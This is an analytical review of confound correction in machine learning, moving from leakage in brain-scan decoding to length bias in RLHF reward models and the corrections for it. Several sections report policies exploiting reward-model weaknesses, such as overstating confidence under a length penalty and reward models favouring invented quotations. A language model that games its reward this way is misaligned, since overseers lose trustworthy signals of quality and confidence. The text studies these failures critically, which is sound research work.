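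Hamdan and colleagues know of no procedure that can rule out leakage, but it is some reassurance when different kinds of adjustment give similar results. *Demographic Shortcuts Account for Most of the Apparent Accuracy* (2026) describes models that distinguish neurological diseases by how patients walk. Correcting all 37 features for age and walking speed lowered the AUC from 0.832 to 0.756, and deleting the nine features that measured absolute durations lowered it to 0.755. If the correction had introduced substantial leakage, the two results would probably have differed.

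### When accuracy falls below chance

Confound regression can also make a model look much worse than it is. Snoek, Miletić and Scholte (2018), in *How to control for confounds in decoding analyses of neuroimaging data*, predicted gender from 217 brain scans. Men have larger brains on average, so to test whether the scans differed in other ways, the researchers corrected every feature for brain size. They first corrected the whole dataset before dividing it for cross-validation, as several earlier studies had done. The classifier's performance often fell significantly below chance. In simulations with 1,000 random features and a confounder identical to the label, the classifier got every case wrong.

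A model that has learned nothing should be right about half the time, so a score of zero needs explaining. If the confounder is gender itself and the data cover 50 men and 50 women, the correction gives each feature the same average for both groups across all 100 people. If five of each are then held out for testing, and the remaining 45 men happen to average 0.1 above the remaining 45 women on some feature, the five held-out men must average 0.9 below the five held-out women to keep the overall averages equal. Any difference between men and women that the classifier learns from the training data is therefore reversed in the test data, and with many features these reversals can together drive the score to zero.

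Snoek and colleagues solved this by fitting the regression only on the training part of each split and applying the same coefficients to the test part. Performance on the brain scans was then lower than without any correction but above chance, and performance on random data was at chance. Correcting the whole dataset usually causes a smaller error in large studies. In *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on four large collections of brain scans and found that it lowered the correlation between predicted and actual values by at most 0.09. Of the mistakes they tested that let test data influence training, it was the only one that consistently made performance look worse.

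Snoek and colleagues concluded that fitting within the training data was the only appropriate method of those they tested. Hamdan and colleagues did that and still found leakage. The results are compatible because Snoek and colleagues used a linear classifier, which can't exploit the patterns that a decision tree can. A 2026 brain-imaging study, *Distributed activity in the human posterior putamen distinguishes goal-directed from habitual control*, calls the method "leakage-safe". The method does prevent leakage from the test data into training, but it can still leak the confounder into the features.

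Researchers can instead balance the data by discarding cases, but this can inflate the classifier's performance. Snoek and colleagues removed people from their sample until brain size and gender were no longer significantly correlated, which meant discarding up to 46 per cent of the sample. Performance often rose, even though the classifier had less data and could no longer use brain size. The discarded people were disproportionately those who were hard to classify. In the most extreme of 1,000 simulated datasets, the classifier misclassified 75 per cent of the discarded cases and 20 per cent of those that remained.

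## Answer length in reward models: removing a bias that carries information

Discarding cases to balance the data can make a reward model less accurate, although it often raised a classifier's performance in the brain-scan study. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on paired answers, then discarded pairs until the longer answer won as often as the shorter one at each difference in length. On WebGPT, a collection of people's judgements of long answers to open-ended questions, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, little better than guessing. On technical questions from Stack Exchange, it fell from 70 to 61.9 per cent.

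### Why engineers adjust for length

On WebGPT, people prefer longer answers only slightly, and always picking the longer one matches their choice 55.7 per cent of the time. The ordinary reward model exaggerated this preference. Among eight answers to the same question, its scores correlated with length at 0.72 on average. Singhal and colleagues tracked the model during training and found that its predictions stayed close to even for most pairs, while its confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favoured the longer answer.

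A language model trained on these scores went from 100 to 230 tokens per answer. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers from before and after training within 20-token bands of length, only 2 per cent of the gain in reward remained. They also trained the model with a formula based only on length in place of the reward model. Its answers beat the starting model's in 56 per cent of comparisons, compared with 58 per cent when it was trained with the learned reward. The judges were language models simulating human annotators, and they may favour long answers too.

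The same experiment gives some evidence that length is more than a nuisance. Picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model produced longer text than training on the length formula did (141 against 118 tokens), but those answers won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the usual penalty on drift from the starting model discouraged repetition, so the model reached its target length by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53 per cent.

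### Information and padding

An answer that explains a second cause or adds an example has to be longer than one that does not. Suppose that length is the sum of information and padding, and that the rater gives full credit for information and partial credit for padding:

length = information + padding,

score = information + k × padding,

where k lies between 0 and 1. Information has variance 1, padding has variance v, and the two are independent. The target quantity is information alone.

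The covariance between score and length is 1 + kv, of which information contributes 1 and padding contributes kv. Dividing by the variance of length gives the slope that residual adjustment uses:

b = (1 + kv) / (1 + v).

Subtracting b × length from the score leaves

(1 − k) / (1 + v) × (v × information − padding).

The adjusted score now penalises padding, which the rater had rewarded. Its correlation with information, compared with that of the original score, is

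before: 1 / √(1 + k²v),

after: √(v / (1 + v)).

Squaring both and cross-multiplying shows that the fully adjusted score is better exactly when k²v² > 1. This requires kv > 1, so padding must account for more than half of the covariance between score and length. The table shows the results for k = 0.5.

| Variance of padding (v) | Slope subtracted (b) | Correlation with information, before | Correlation with information, after |
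|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 0.71 | 0.89 |

The regression slope b is too steep in every row. Subtracting k × length would cancel the padding and leave (1 − k) × information, which ranks answers perfectly. But b is always larger than k, because the regression also attributes to length the effect of the information that came with it. When k is 0.5, subtracting length times any coefficient between 0 and 0.67 improves the score, and a larger coefficient makes it worse.

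An engineer could estimate k by padding some answers without adding information and measuring how much their scores rise. The correlation between score and length does not determine k.

Accuracy at predicting raters' choices also doesn't show whether adjustment helps. If information and padding both follow bell curves, the adjusted score agrees with the rater on about 60 per cent of pairs both when v is 1, where adjustment hurts, and when v is 4, where it helps.

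The calculation treats padding as harmless. If padding wastes the reader's time, the ideal score would penalize it, and full adjustment would do better than it does in the table.

### The same correction for every question

The balance of information and padding in a longer answer probably varies with the question. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to explain something "like I'm five", which invites a long answer, with a question about what makes garlic spicy, which does not. They attribute the accuracy losses they measured on WebGPT to applying the same length correction to both kinds of question.

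They compared two uniform corrections. One balances the data, as Singhal and colleagues did. The other, ODIN, gives the reward model two output layers, trains one to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, and then throws the length layer away. Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length layer and adds a third layer, which reads only the question and sets a weight w:

reward = quality score + w(question) × length score.

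All figures except the correlations are percentages.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation with length | Failures, longer answer preferred | Failures, shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 62.2 | 0.51 | 19 | 64 |
| Balanced data | 59.1 | −0.11 | 44 | 37 |
| ODIN | 57.9 | −0.07 | 45 | 39 |
| Weight set by question | 63.2 | −0.02 | 30 | 47 |

Bu and colleagues sorted the pairs by which answer people had preferred, not by anything about the question. They call the pairs where people preferred the longer answer "length-sensitive" (fourth column) and those where people preferred the shorter one "length-neutral" (last column). A score that always chose the longer answer would never fail on the first group and would always fail on the second. Removing a preference for length therefore tends to raise failures in the fourth column and lower them in the last, whether or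 not length carried information. This pattern by itself doesn't support their conclusion that uniform corrections fail where length plays a legitimate role.

The failure rates show that both uniform corrections went slightly too far. With either correction, the reward model fails more often when people preferred the longer answer, and its scores correlate negatively with length. However, the rates are not exact. Combined with the overall accuracies, they imply that people preferred the shorter answer in 39 per cent of pairs for one method and 50 per cent for another, although the test pairs should be the same.

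An experiment on four advice forums gives better evidence that the value of length depends on the question. Bu and colleagues lengthened one answer in each pair, shortened the other, and measured how much accuracy depended on which one they had lengthened. ODIN relied little on length in any forum, while the question-dependent method relied on it more in forums where human ratings correlated more strongly with length.

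That method was more accurate than an unadjusted reward model on a collection of assistant dialogues (65.1 against 63.4 per cent), but less accurate on Stack Exchange questions (59.1 against 60.7) and when Bu and colleagues built the reward model from either of two other language models (63.3 against 64.5, and 62.9 against 63.3). It beat both uniform corrections in all of these tests.

Bu and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward model. They had GPT-4o compare each policy's answers with those of the policy trained on unadjusted rewards, whose answers averaged 261 tokens.

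| Reward model used in training | Average tokens | Wins (%) | Ties (%) | Losses (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data | 125 | 25 | 30 | 45 |
| ODIN | 206 | 28 | 41 | 31 |
| Weight set by question | 228 | 37 | 35 | 28 |

The balanced data produced answers even shorter than the starting model's 198 tokens, and those answers clearly lost. The other differences are less certain. Every win rate in both subsets is a multiple of 2 per cent, which suggests that each subset has only 50 questions. With 100 questions in total, 37 wins against 28 losses could easily be due to chance. GPT-4o may also favour longer answers, and Bu and colleagues did not correct for that.

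### Corrections that helped

Singhal and colleagues also tried adding data instead of discarding it. They took answers that had lost a comparison and made each one the winner of a new pair, against an answer to an unrelated question. The reward model then has to learn that an answer should address its question, and length helps little with that. Accuracy rose from 61.5 to 62.5 per cent on WebGPT and from 70 to 72.6 per cent on Stack Exchange, and stayed at 80 per cent on synthetic dialogues. The correlation with length fell in all three datasets, including from 0.72 to 0.35 on WebGPT.

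*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* applies a similar idea to length itself, using a balancing method called counterfactual augmentation. In the information-and-padding model, training on its pairs of responses with the same content but different lengths teaches the reward model to give no credit for padding, without penalizing information. This should avoid the error that regression introduces.

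A correction can also be applied to a reward model after training. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) uses a batch of answers the model has already scored to estimate the average reward at each length, giving most weight to answers of similar length. It then subtracts that average from each answer's score. This is residual adjustment with a flexible curve instead of a straight line. It requires no new labels, and correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor.

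Combining this correction with a small fixed penalty on length raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test set, by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models. Four models became less accurate, by about a point at most. Models whose scores had barely depended on length changed little. Applying the same method to formatting, by subtracting the average reward for a given number of headings, lists and bold phrases, raised accuracy by nearly 2 points.

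The method assumes that answers of any two lengths are equally good on average. This is false in the information-and-padding model, where longer answers contain more information, so the correction should remove some of what raters legitimately value. The gains suggest that on RewardBench the error from padding was larger than the error from this removal. Huang and colleagues also used the corrected scores to choose training examples for two language models. The models' length-adjusted win rates against a reference model were about 9.5 and 7 points higher than with the original scores. This measure favors a length correction, but the models' scores also fell less on eight ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning.

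*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiMi-RM, a method that corrects the reward model during training. A small second network learns to predict the reward from length alone. The reward model then learns to predict people's choices while keeping its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. Training alternates between the two networks. The table shows the percentage accuracy of reward models built from the language model Qwen2.5-7B.

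| Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 70.1 | 80.7 | 56.9 |
| Fixed length penalty | 70.5 | 79.8 | 59.0 |
| ODIN | 70.1 | 78.6 | 59.5 |
| FiMi-RM | 69.8 | 73.6 | 65.7 |

FiMi-RM made accuracy much more uniform but lowered overall accuracy by 0.4 points. With a second language model, Gemma2-9B, all three corrections raised overall accuracy by about a point.

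ODIN barely lowered accuracy here, although it had lowered it by more than 4 points on WebGPT. The data probably explain much of the difference. Zhao and colleagues used the same collection of assistant dialogues as Bu and colleagues, who also found a loss of only 0.3 points on it but a loss of more than 6 points on Stack Exchange questions. Length may carry more information in answers to technical and open-ended questions than in these dialogues, or raters may have rewarded padding more in those answers.

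Better evidence for FiMi-RM comes from the answers it selects. When Zhao and colleagues used it to pick the best of eight answers, the win rate against the starting model rose from 73.8 to 76.4 per cent, while average length fell from 148 to 125 tokens. This win rate was not corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers, so the shorter answers won more often despite that bias. Training on preferences labelled by FiMi-RM also improved scores on two other benchmarks, one for conversation and one for instruction following.

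In the fitted curve, reward rose almost in proportion to length up to about 100 tokens, then levelled off and sometimes fell. A correction with a single coefficient, which assumes a straight line, would therefore correct short answers too little and long ones too much. But we would also expect this shape if the first hundred tokens of an answer held most of its information, so part of what FiMi-RM removes as bias may be legitimate. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people's preferences may not be entirely independent of length.

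### When the correlation with length should rise

Newer reward models may already have the opposite fault. Fein and colleagues tested five of them on school mathematics problems, using a short correct solution, an incorrect solution of similar length, and a wordy rewrite of the correct solution that was nearly three times as long. Because the rewrite gives the same answer as the short correct solution, any difference between their scores is almost entirely due to padding.

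The oldest model, DeBERTa, ranked the correct solution above the incorrect one 49.5 per cent of the time when the correct solution was short, which is about chance, and 83.7 per cent of the time when it was wordy. The four newer models, whose developers had selected training data to prevent a preference for length, did worse on the wordy solutions. A model from the Allen Institute for AI ranked the correct solution higher 81.2 per cent of the time when it was short, but only 56.2 per cent when it was wordy. Its training had led it to penalise padding so heavily that it often ranked a wrong answer higher.

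Fein and colleagues then removed the direction that encodes wordiness from each model's internal activations. The Allen Institute model's accuracy rose to 75.5 per cent on wordy solutions and hardly changed on short ones. DeBERTa's accuracy fell to about 46 per cent on both, because the correction removed the bias that had been the only reason it seemed able to do the task.

On RewardBench 2, a broader test set that was not used to fit the correction, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.61 to 0.07 for DeBERTa but rose from 0.37 to 0.44 for the Allen Institute model. The correction was meant to stop wordiness from changing the score of an equally correct answer, not to bring the correlation to zero. If a model penalises wordiness, removing that penalty should raise the correlation, so the rise does not show that the correction failed.

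In the information-and-padding model, a score can penalise padding and still correlate positively with length. With v = 1 and k = −0.5, padding lowers the score, but the correlation between score and length is 0.32 because longer answers still contain more information. Setting k to zero makes the score perfect and raises the correlation to 0.71.

The correction may still have reduced accuracy. The Allen Institute model's accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell from 79.8 to 77.9 per cent, and the average over all five models fell from 70.1 to 69.3. Fein and colleagues report no meaningful loss, but they treated any fall of less than 5 points as acceptable in their statistical test.

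When a reward model chooses among answers to a question, only differences between those answers matter, but a correlation calculated across a whole test set also reflects differences between questions. Fein and colleagues therefore had each model choose the best of 64 answers to the same question. With corrections fitted on separate questions of the same kind, the average size of the correlation within a question fell from 0.10 to 0.04. The selected answers did better in length-adjusted comparisons for four of the five models. They also did better on average than answers selected with Huang and colleagues' calibration, which estimates one curve for all questions. On school mathematics, the share of correct selections rose from 62.1 to 62.8 per cent.

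### Length penalties in mathematics

A mathematical solution may be long because it is padded or because it contains a necessary step. *CoLD* examines reward models that score each step of a solution separately. For every problem, the reward model had to choose among 16 solutions, made up of eight originals and a copy of each, lengthened by repeating or rewording steps. Accuracy is the same whether the model picks a solution or its padded copy, so any change in accuracy comes from choosing between different solutions.

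The table shows the percentage of correct choices, averaged over two sets of problems, for solutions written by three language models. CoLD combines a small length penalty with a second network that estimates the bias. This network receives a scrambled version of each step, so it cannot easily use the step's meaning.

| Correction | Llama-3-70B | MetaMath-Mistral-7B | MuggleMath-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
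| None | 57.9 | 48.2 | 44.8 |
| Fixed length penalty | 58.2 | 48.4 | 44.7 |
| Bu and colleagues | 57.6 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| Huang and colleagues | 54.3 | 41.2 | 37.1 |
| CoLD | 61.5 | 49.3 | 45.9 |

(The paper prints an average of 47.2 for Huang and colleagues' method on Llama-3-70B, but the two scores behind it average 54.3.)

A plain penalty shortened the chosen solutions by 6 to 14 per cent but made almost no difference to accuracy. According to the paper, such a penalty can lower accuracy, and one of its tables shows a fall from 44.8 to 43.2 per cent on the harder problems. But the main results give 44.8 per cent for the same test, and only that figure fits the average printed in both tables, so 43.2 is probably a misprint.

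The methods of Bu et al. and Huang et al. lowered accuracy more clearly, but this is weak evidence that they over-adjusted. With Bu et al.'s method, the reward model chose longer solutions than it did without correction, for all three language models. Both methods were designed for whole answers and may not suit single steps.

Making the length penalty too strong did the clearest harm. CoLD worked best overall with a penalty of 0.0001 per token. Raising it to 0.1 lowered accuracy from 61.5 to 53.7 per cent for Llama-3-70B, from 49.3 to 35.3 for MetaMath-Mistral-7B and from 45.9 to 32.6 for MuggleMath-13B. The reward for a step lies between 0 and 1, so at 0.1 per token, ten extra tokens subtract the full range of the reward, and the reward model's ranking depends almost entirely on brevity.

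## Penalising length while training a language model: the pressure moves elsewhere

In the mathematics tests, a length penalty only affected which finished solution a reward model chose. During training, it also affects what the policy writes. The policy can shorten its answers by cutting padding, but also by cutting other content, such as a warning that the answer may be wrong.

Lamparth and colleagues use the term "reward bias substitution" for cases where engineers make a score depend less on one unwanted feature and the policy then exploits another. Something similar happened to the image classifiers that made more mistakes about misleading objects after a correction for backgrounds.

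Their main experiment used Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a language model with 3 billion parameters, and a fixed reward model called Skywork-Reward-V2. For each prompt from UltraFeedback, the policy wrote four answers of at most 256 tokens. Training made an answer more likely if it scored above the average of its group, and less likely if it scored below. The reward was

reward model's score − λ × tokens / 100,

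so at λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens cost 8 points. The researchers set λ to 0, 4 and 8 and trained four policies at each setting, with different random seeds.

They then asked each policy 1,000 TriviaQA questions, which it had to answer in its own words while stating the probability that its answer was correct. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The AUROC in the table is the same measure as the AUC used earlier for risk scores. Here it is the chance that a correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one.

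| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average answer length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| AUROC of confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Calibration error | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended and left MMLU scores unchanged, but at λ = 8 the policy answered far fewer trivia questions correctly and stated slightly more confidence in its answers. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both problems and called the penalty a success.

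The runs with λ = 0 test whether training on the reward model makes the policy overconfident even without the length penalty. They used the same reward model, prompts and number of training steps as the penalised runs, and their accuracy, confidence and AUROC all stayed within a point of their starting values, so the harm came from the penalty.

AUROC fell to 0.65, which means that stated confidence had become a worse guide to which answers were right. Scaling the probabilities back down would not fix this, because AUROC depends only on their order and would not have changed if the policy had merely inflated them all.

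Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the policy learned to stop hedging. Hedges add length, so a length penalty further discourages them, and other studies have found that reward models already give lower scores to correct answers that contain them. This reward model also has other weaknesses that a policy could exploit. An audit by Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), cited by Lamparth and colleagues, tested 17 features of its preferred answers. The reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model disfavoured, including invented quotations and triple spaces between words.

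### How well the experiment supports substitution

Most of the increase in overconfidence comes from lower accuracy. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 points without a penalty and by 43 points at λ = 8. Of the additional 19 points, 15 come from the fall in accuracy and 4 from the rise in confidence. Dropping a hedge does not turn a right answer into a wrong one, so the proposed mechanism leaves most of the change unexplained.

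Brevity might explain it more directly. A small model may recall a fact more reliably after writing something related to it, and a policy trained to be brief would skip that step. TriviaQA answers consist of one guess and one probability, which leaves little to cut, but the researchers measured length on UltraFeedback prompts, not on these answers. Limiting the λ = 0 policies to the number of tokens that the λ = 8 policies used on TriviaQA would test this explanation. MMLU can't test it, because the answer is a single letter whatever the penalty.

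The policy may also have refused to answer more often. Lamparth and colleagues did not measure refusals but consider them an unlikely explanation, partly because the grader compared answers with a reference. But such a grader would presumably mark a refusal as wrong, so its use does not rule out refusals. Lamparth and colleagues also report that Miao and colleagues (2025) saw excessive refusals in models trained with the same kind of penalty.

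The published figures suggest that some replies may have been unusable. If accuracy and calibration error are computed from the same answers, calibration error can't be smaller than the gap between average confidence and accuracy. At λ = 8, the calibration error is 41 points but the gap is 43, which is slightly too large a difference to be explained by rounding. This could happen if replies without a readable probability were counted as wrong but left out of the calibration error.

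The size of the effect is also uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for TriviaQA accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 per cent. With 1,000 questions, sampling error would account for only about 3 points either way, so the four runs must have differed a great deal. At λ = 4 the changes went in the same direction but were of borderline statistical significance.

More basically, the experiment used a fixed penalty, not an adjustment estimated from the reward model's length bias. There may have been little bias to remove. Among answers to the same open-ended prompt, the reward model's scores had a correlation of only 0.13 with length. Training without a penalty lengthened answers by just 12 tokens, although the 256-token limit may have restricted that growth. Answers were slightly shorter than before training at λ = 4, and 22 tokens shorter at λ = 8. The larger penalty may therefore have created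 a preference for short answers instead of cancelling one for long answers.

The experiment shows that a length penalty can damage factual recall and calibration while the score on a standard benchmark stays flat. The evidence that the policy exploited confidence in place of length is weaker. Lamparth and colleagues did not check whether the reward depended more on confidence after the penalty, and they used only one small policy, one reward model and one set of prompts.

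### Six possible outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policy trained on the original score with the one trained on the corrected score. They check whether the true reward changed, and whether any unwanted feature changed besides the one the engineers targeted.

| True reward | No other unwanted feature changed | Another unwanted feature changed |
|---|---|---|
| Rose | Success | Success with a side effect |
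| Stayed the same | No effect | Substitution (neutral) |
| Fell | Overcorrection | Substitution (harmful) |

They classify the λ = 8 result as harmful substitution, treating TriviaQA accuracy as the true reward and confidence as the other unwanted feature. Someone who considered the 4-point rise in confidence incidental would call the result overcorrection.

If the problem is overcorrection, a weaker correction may be enough. The researchers recommend trying several strengths and checking whether any improves the true reward. If none does, the correction is probably removing something valuable. In their experiment, neither λ = 4 nor λ = 8 improved TriviaQA accuracy, though a smaller penalty might have.

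A correction can also fall into a different category if engineers fit it to different audit data. For example, human raters and language-model judges may link length to flattery differently, so a length correction fitted to one group's choices could have different side effects from one fitted to the other's.

### Why audit data cannot separate the outcomes

To prove that audit data alone cannot distinguish between these outcomes, Lamparth and colleagues change only the starting policy and keep the audit data, score and correction the same.

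Suppose the score is length + confidence + quality, and the true reward is quality alone. The correction removes length, leaving confidence + quality. The three features are uncorrelated in the audit data, so the correction looks perfect.

Training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(score / β). If the features follow bell curves with variance one in the starting policy's answers, this raises the average of each feature by its covariance with the score, divided by β. Removing length from the score therefore changes the averages by

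change in confidence = −(correlation of length and confidence) / β,

change in quality = −(correlation of length and quality) / β.

These correlations are across the starting policy's answers, which the audit data do not contain. In the table, β is 1 and confidence and quality are uncorrelated.

| Correlation of length and confidence | Correlation of length and quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
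|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Every benchmark score on the audit data is the same in all four rows, even if the benchmark uses the true reward. More questions or measured features would not help, as long as they describe the same fixed answers.

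The published proof uses a correlation of +0.5 where this table has −0.5 for length and confidence. With the published value, removing length also reduces the second unwanted feature, so the policy exploits it less than before. This still counts as substitution, because the definition covers any change in another unwanted feature, including an improvement. Reversing the sign leaves the argument intact and gives a case that fits the name "substitution". Under this loose definition, a correction for length that also reduced flattery would not count as a clean success, so developers need to report the direction of any side effect.

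The theorem shows that audit scores can fail, but it doesn't show that they usually do. Lamparth and colleagues cite an experiment by Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), who trained ten reward models on labels with varying amounts of noise and then optimised policies against those models. Accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the reward models worked for selecting answers, and 0.61 with how well they worked for training. Audit accuracy is thus informative, but reward models with similar accuracy produced policies of quite different quality.

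There is also an exception when the audit answers come from the starting policy. An engineer who knows β can then weight each answer by exp(score / β) and estimate the trained policy's averages without training it. This works poorly when β is small, because a few rare, high-scoring answers get nearly all the weight.

According to a second theorem, developers can always identify the outcome if they know the average true reward and the average of every unwanted feature under both policies. This nearly restates the definitions, and it assumes someone can measure the true reward and list all the unwanted features. In practice, developers can rule out substitution only among the features they list. Lamparth and colleagues recommend including at least length, confidence and flattery, and testing every correction on two different starting policies.

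They also recommend reporting how much a correction changes the spread of the scores. Halving every score has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore make the policy look less biased simply because the policy has moved less from its starting point.

### Two published corrections, tested again

Lamparth and colleagues re-tested two corrections that had reduced length bias when first reported. Huang and colleagues' calibration subtracts the average reward at each length, and Fein and colleagues' method removes a length direction from the reward model's activations. In the new tests, five reward models each picked the best of several answers to the same prompt.

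On AlpacaEval, a set of open-ended instructions, calibration reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across all answers, but the results were much worse among answers to the same prompt. The table gives the correlation within prompts. The mathematics test uses school problems from the GSM8K collection.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before | AlpacaEval, after calibration | GSM8K, before | GSM8K, after calibration |
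|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.297 | 0.015 |
| Allen Institute | −0.061 | −0.099 | 0.030 | 0.146 |
| Skywork (Llama, 8B) | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 8B) | 0.065 | −0.138 | −0.005 | 0.134 |
| Skywork (Qwen, 0.6B) | 0.088 | −0.228 | −0.024 | 0.074 |

For example, suppose a factual question has answers of 100 and 200 tokens, which score 1.0 and 1.5, while an essay question has answers of 300 and 400 tokens, which score 4.0 and 4.5. A line fitted to all four answers rises by 1.3 points per 100 tokens, mostly because the essay answers score higher overall. Subtracting that line brings the overall correlation between length and score to zero. But the longer answer to each question, which scored 0.5 points higher than the shorter one before the adjustment, now scores 0.8 points lower.

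In mathematics, the error is in the opposite direction. Harder problems probably need longer solutions and receive lower scores, so the average reward falls with length across problems. Subtracting this average from the reward therefore adds an incentive for longer solutions to the same problem.

Calibration did not consistently improve the selected answers. In length-adjusted comparisons, the calibrated choices beat the uncorrected ones significantly less than half the time for two reward models (48.7 and 48.2 per cent) and slightly more than half the time for two others. With the Allen Institute model, accuracy on the mathematics problems fell from 71.5 to 67.9 per cent.

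Removing the length direction did better on average, as Fein and colleagues had reported. The exception was the Allen Institute model, whose new choices won only 46.2 per cent of comparisons, a larger loss than calibration caused.

This re-test supports the claim that a correction can pass on pooled data and fail where the reward model is used to choose. It does not show substitution, because the researchers measured no unwanted feature other than length. It is also not a neutral comparison of the methods. Lamparth and Fein co-wrote the papers on both the re-test and the activation method, and the re-test used calibration at its default strength, although Huang and colleagues let users adjust it.

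### What earlier studies measured

Lamparth and colleagues also surveyed 30 published corrections for biases in preference learning and found that no study had reported enough to establish a clean success. In five cases the true reward fell in at least one setting, though the evidence for two of these comes from the re-test above. Another 12 studies showed that the trained policy improved, but did not report changes in a stated list of other unwanted features. The remaining 13 did not measure the policy's true reward, and none of the 30 measured its confidence.

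Unsurprisingly, none of these studies met the standard, since they came out before anyone proposed it. The survey shows how little developers know about side effects, but it doesn't measure how often they occur.

Substitution requires unwanted features that are related to one another. Lamparth and colleagues tested for one such link, between length and flattery, in 14,375 responses by eight language models to posts on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Other users had judged every poster to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the poster anyway were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Telling people they did nothing wrong probably takes less explanation than telling them they did. When the researchers instead asked for a simple verdict, they found no reliable link with length.

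The training experiment did not find that a length penalty encourages flattery, although the forum result suggests it could. After a policy answered correctly, the researchers asked "are you sure?" and counted how often it switched to a wrong answer. The rate was 65 per cent before training. After training, it was 58 per cent at λ = 0, 65 per cent at λ = 4 and 60 per cent at λ = 8. Giving in to doubt is a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct, so the forum result still needs a direct test.

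### Shorter answers without lost quality

Two other methods from 2026 shorten answers during training with little or no reported loss of quality, and neither subtracts a fixed penalty per token. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) argue that such a penalty lets a policy gain reward just by being brief, however bad the answer is. In their tests, subtracting a length penalty lowered task performance at every strength they tried.

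Their alternative, group-relative reward rescaling, divides the reward by a factor that depends on length:

rescaled reward = reward / (1 + α × length / average length in the group).

With α at 0.3, halving an answer of average length adds 0.09 to a reward of 0.9 but 0.01 to a reward of 0.1, so the policy gains little from shortening a bad answer. Each answer's length is compared with the lengths of other answers to the same prompt, so hard questions can still have long answers.

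On AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, accuracy was 44.0 per cent with an average of 8,760 tokens, compared with 41.0 per cent and 12,885 tokens after ordinary training. On an easier mathematics test, accuracy rose from 87.2 to 88.7 per cent with less than half the tokens. These results provide little evidence about reward bias substitution, because the reward came from checking the answer, and a policy can't earn that reward by sounding confident. Li and colleagues also report that their method preserved performance when training used a learned reward model, which is the more relevant case.

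In *QUALITY DETERMINES DIRECTION, LENGTH SHAPES MAGNITUDE*, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026) found that rescaling rewards by length can reverse the direction of training on open-ended tasks. Suppose a group has two answers, a 300-token answer with a reward of 0.80 and a 100-token answer with a reward of 0.74. With α at 0.3, the rescaled rewards are 0.55 and 0.64, so training suppresses the better answer and reinforces the worse one. In stored training data, rescaling caused such reversals for 11.7 per cent of answers when rewards were graded, but for only 0.3 per cent when the researchers converted the same rewards to pass or fail.

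Their method, quality-gated length control, first uses the reward model's scores alone to decide which answers to reinforce. It then gives a bonus to those that are shorter than the average reinforced answer. The bonus is larger when the reinforced answers have similar scores, and it can never turn reinforcement into suppression or the reverse. In the example, the answer with 0.80 stays reinforced.

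Weng and colleagues used the same reward model as Lamparth and colleagues. They trained two language models and averaged their scores on tests of instruction following, hard prompts and creative writing.

| Training | Qwen3-4B, score | Qwen3-4B, tokens | GLM-4.7-Flash, score | GLM-4.7-Flash, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 3,792 | 43.0 | 6,571 |
| Reward model only | 32.0 | 4,207 | 60.3 | 7,199 |
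| Group-relative rescaling | 29.2 | 2,824 | 55.1 | 4,780 |
| Quality-gated control | 32.3 | 2,845 | 60.0 | 4,904 |

Quality-gated control shortened answers by about a third and kept nearly all of the improvement from training. Rescaling kept only 70 to 75 per cent of the improvement at a similar answer length, so here it did trade some improvement for shorter answers. With a weaker setting on Qwen3-4B, rescaling kept 94 per cent of the improvement and shortened answers by 17 per cent.

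The reversals explain part of the difference. When Weng and colleagues cancelled every update that rescaling had reversed, rescaling kept 87 per cent of the improvement on Qwen3-4B, up from 75 per cent, at almost the same length. But preserving the direction of the updates was not enough by itself, since a version of their own method with a bonus of constant strength kept only 82 per cent.

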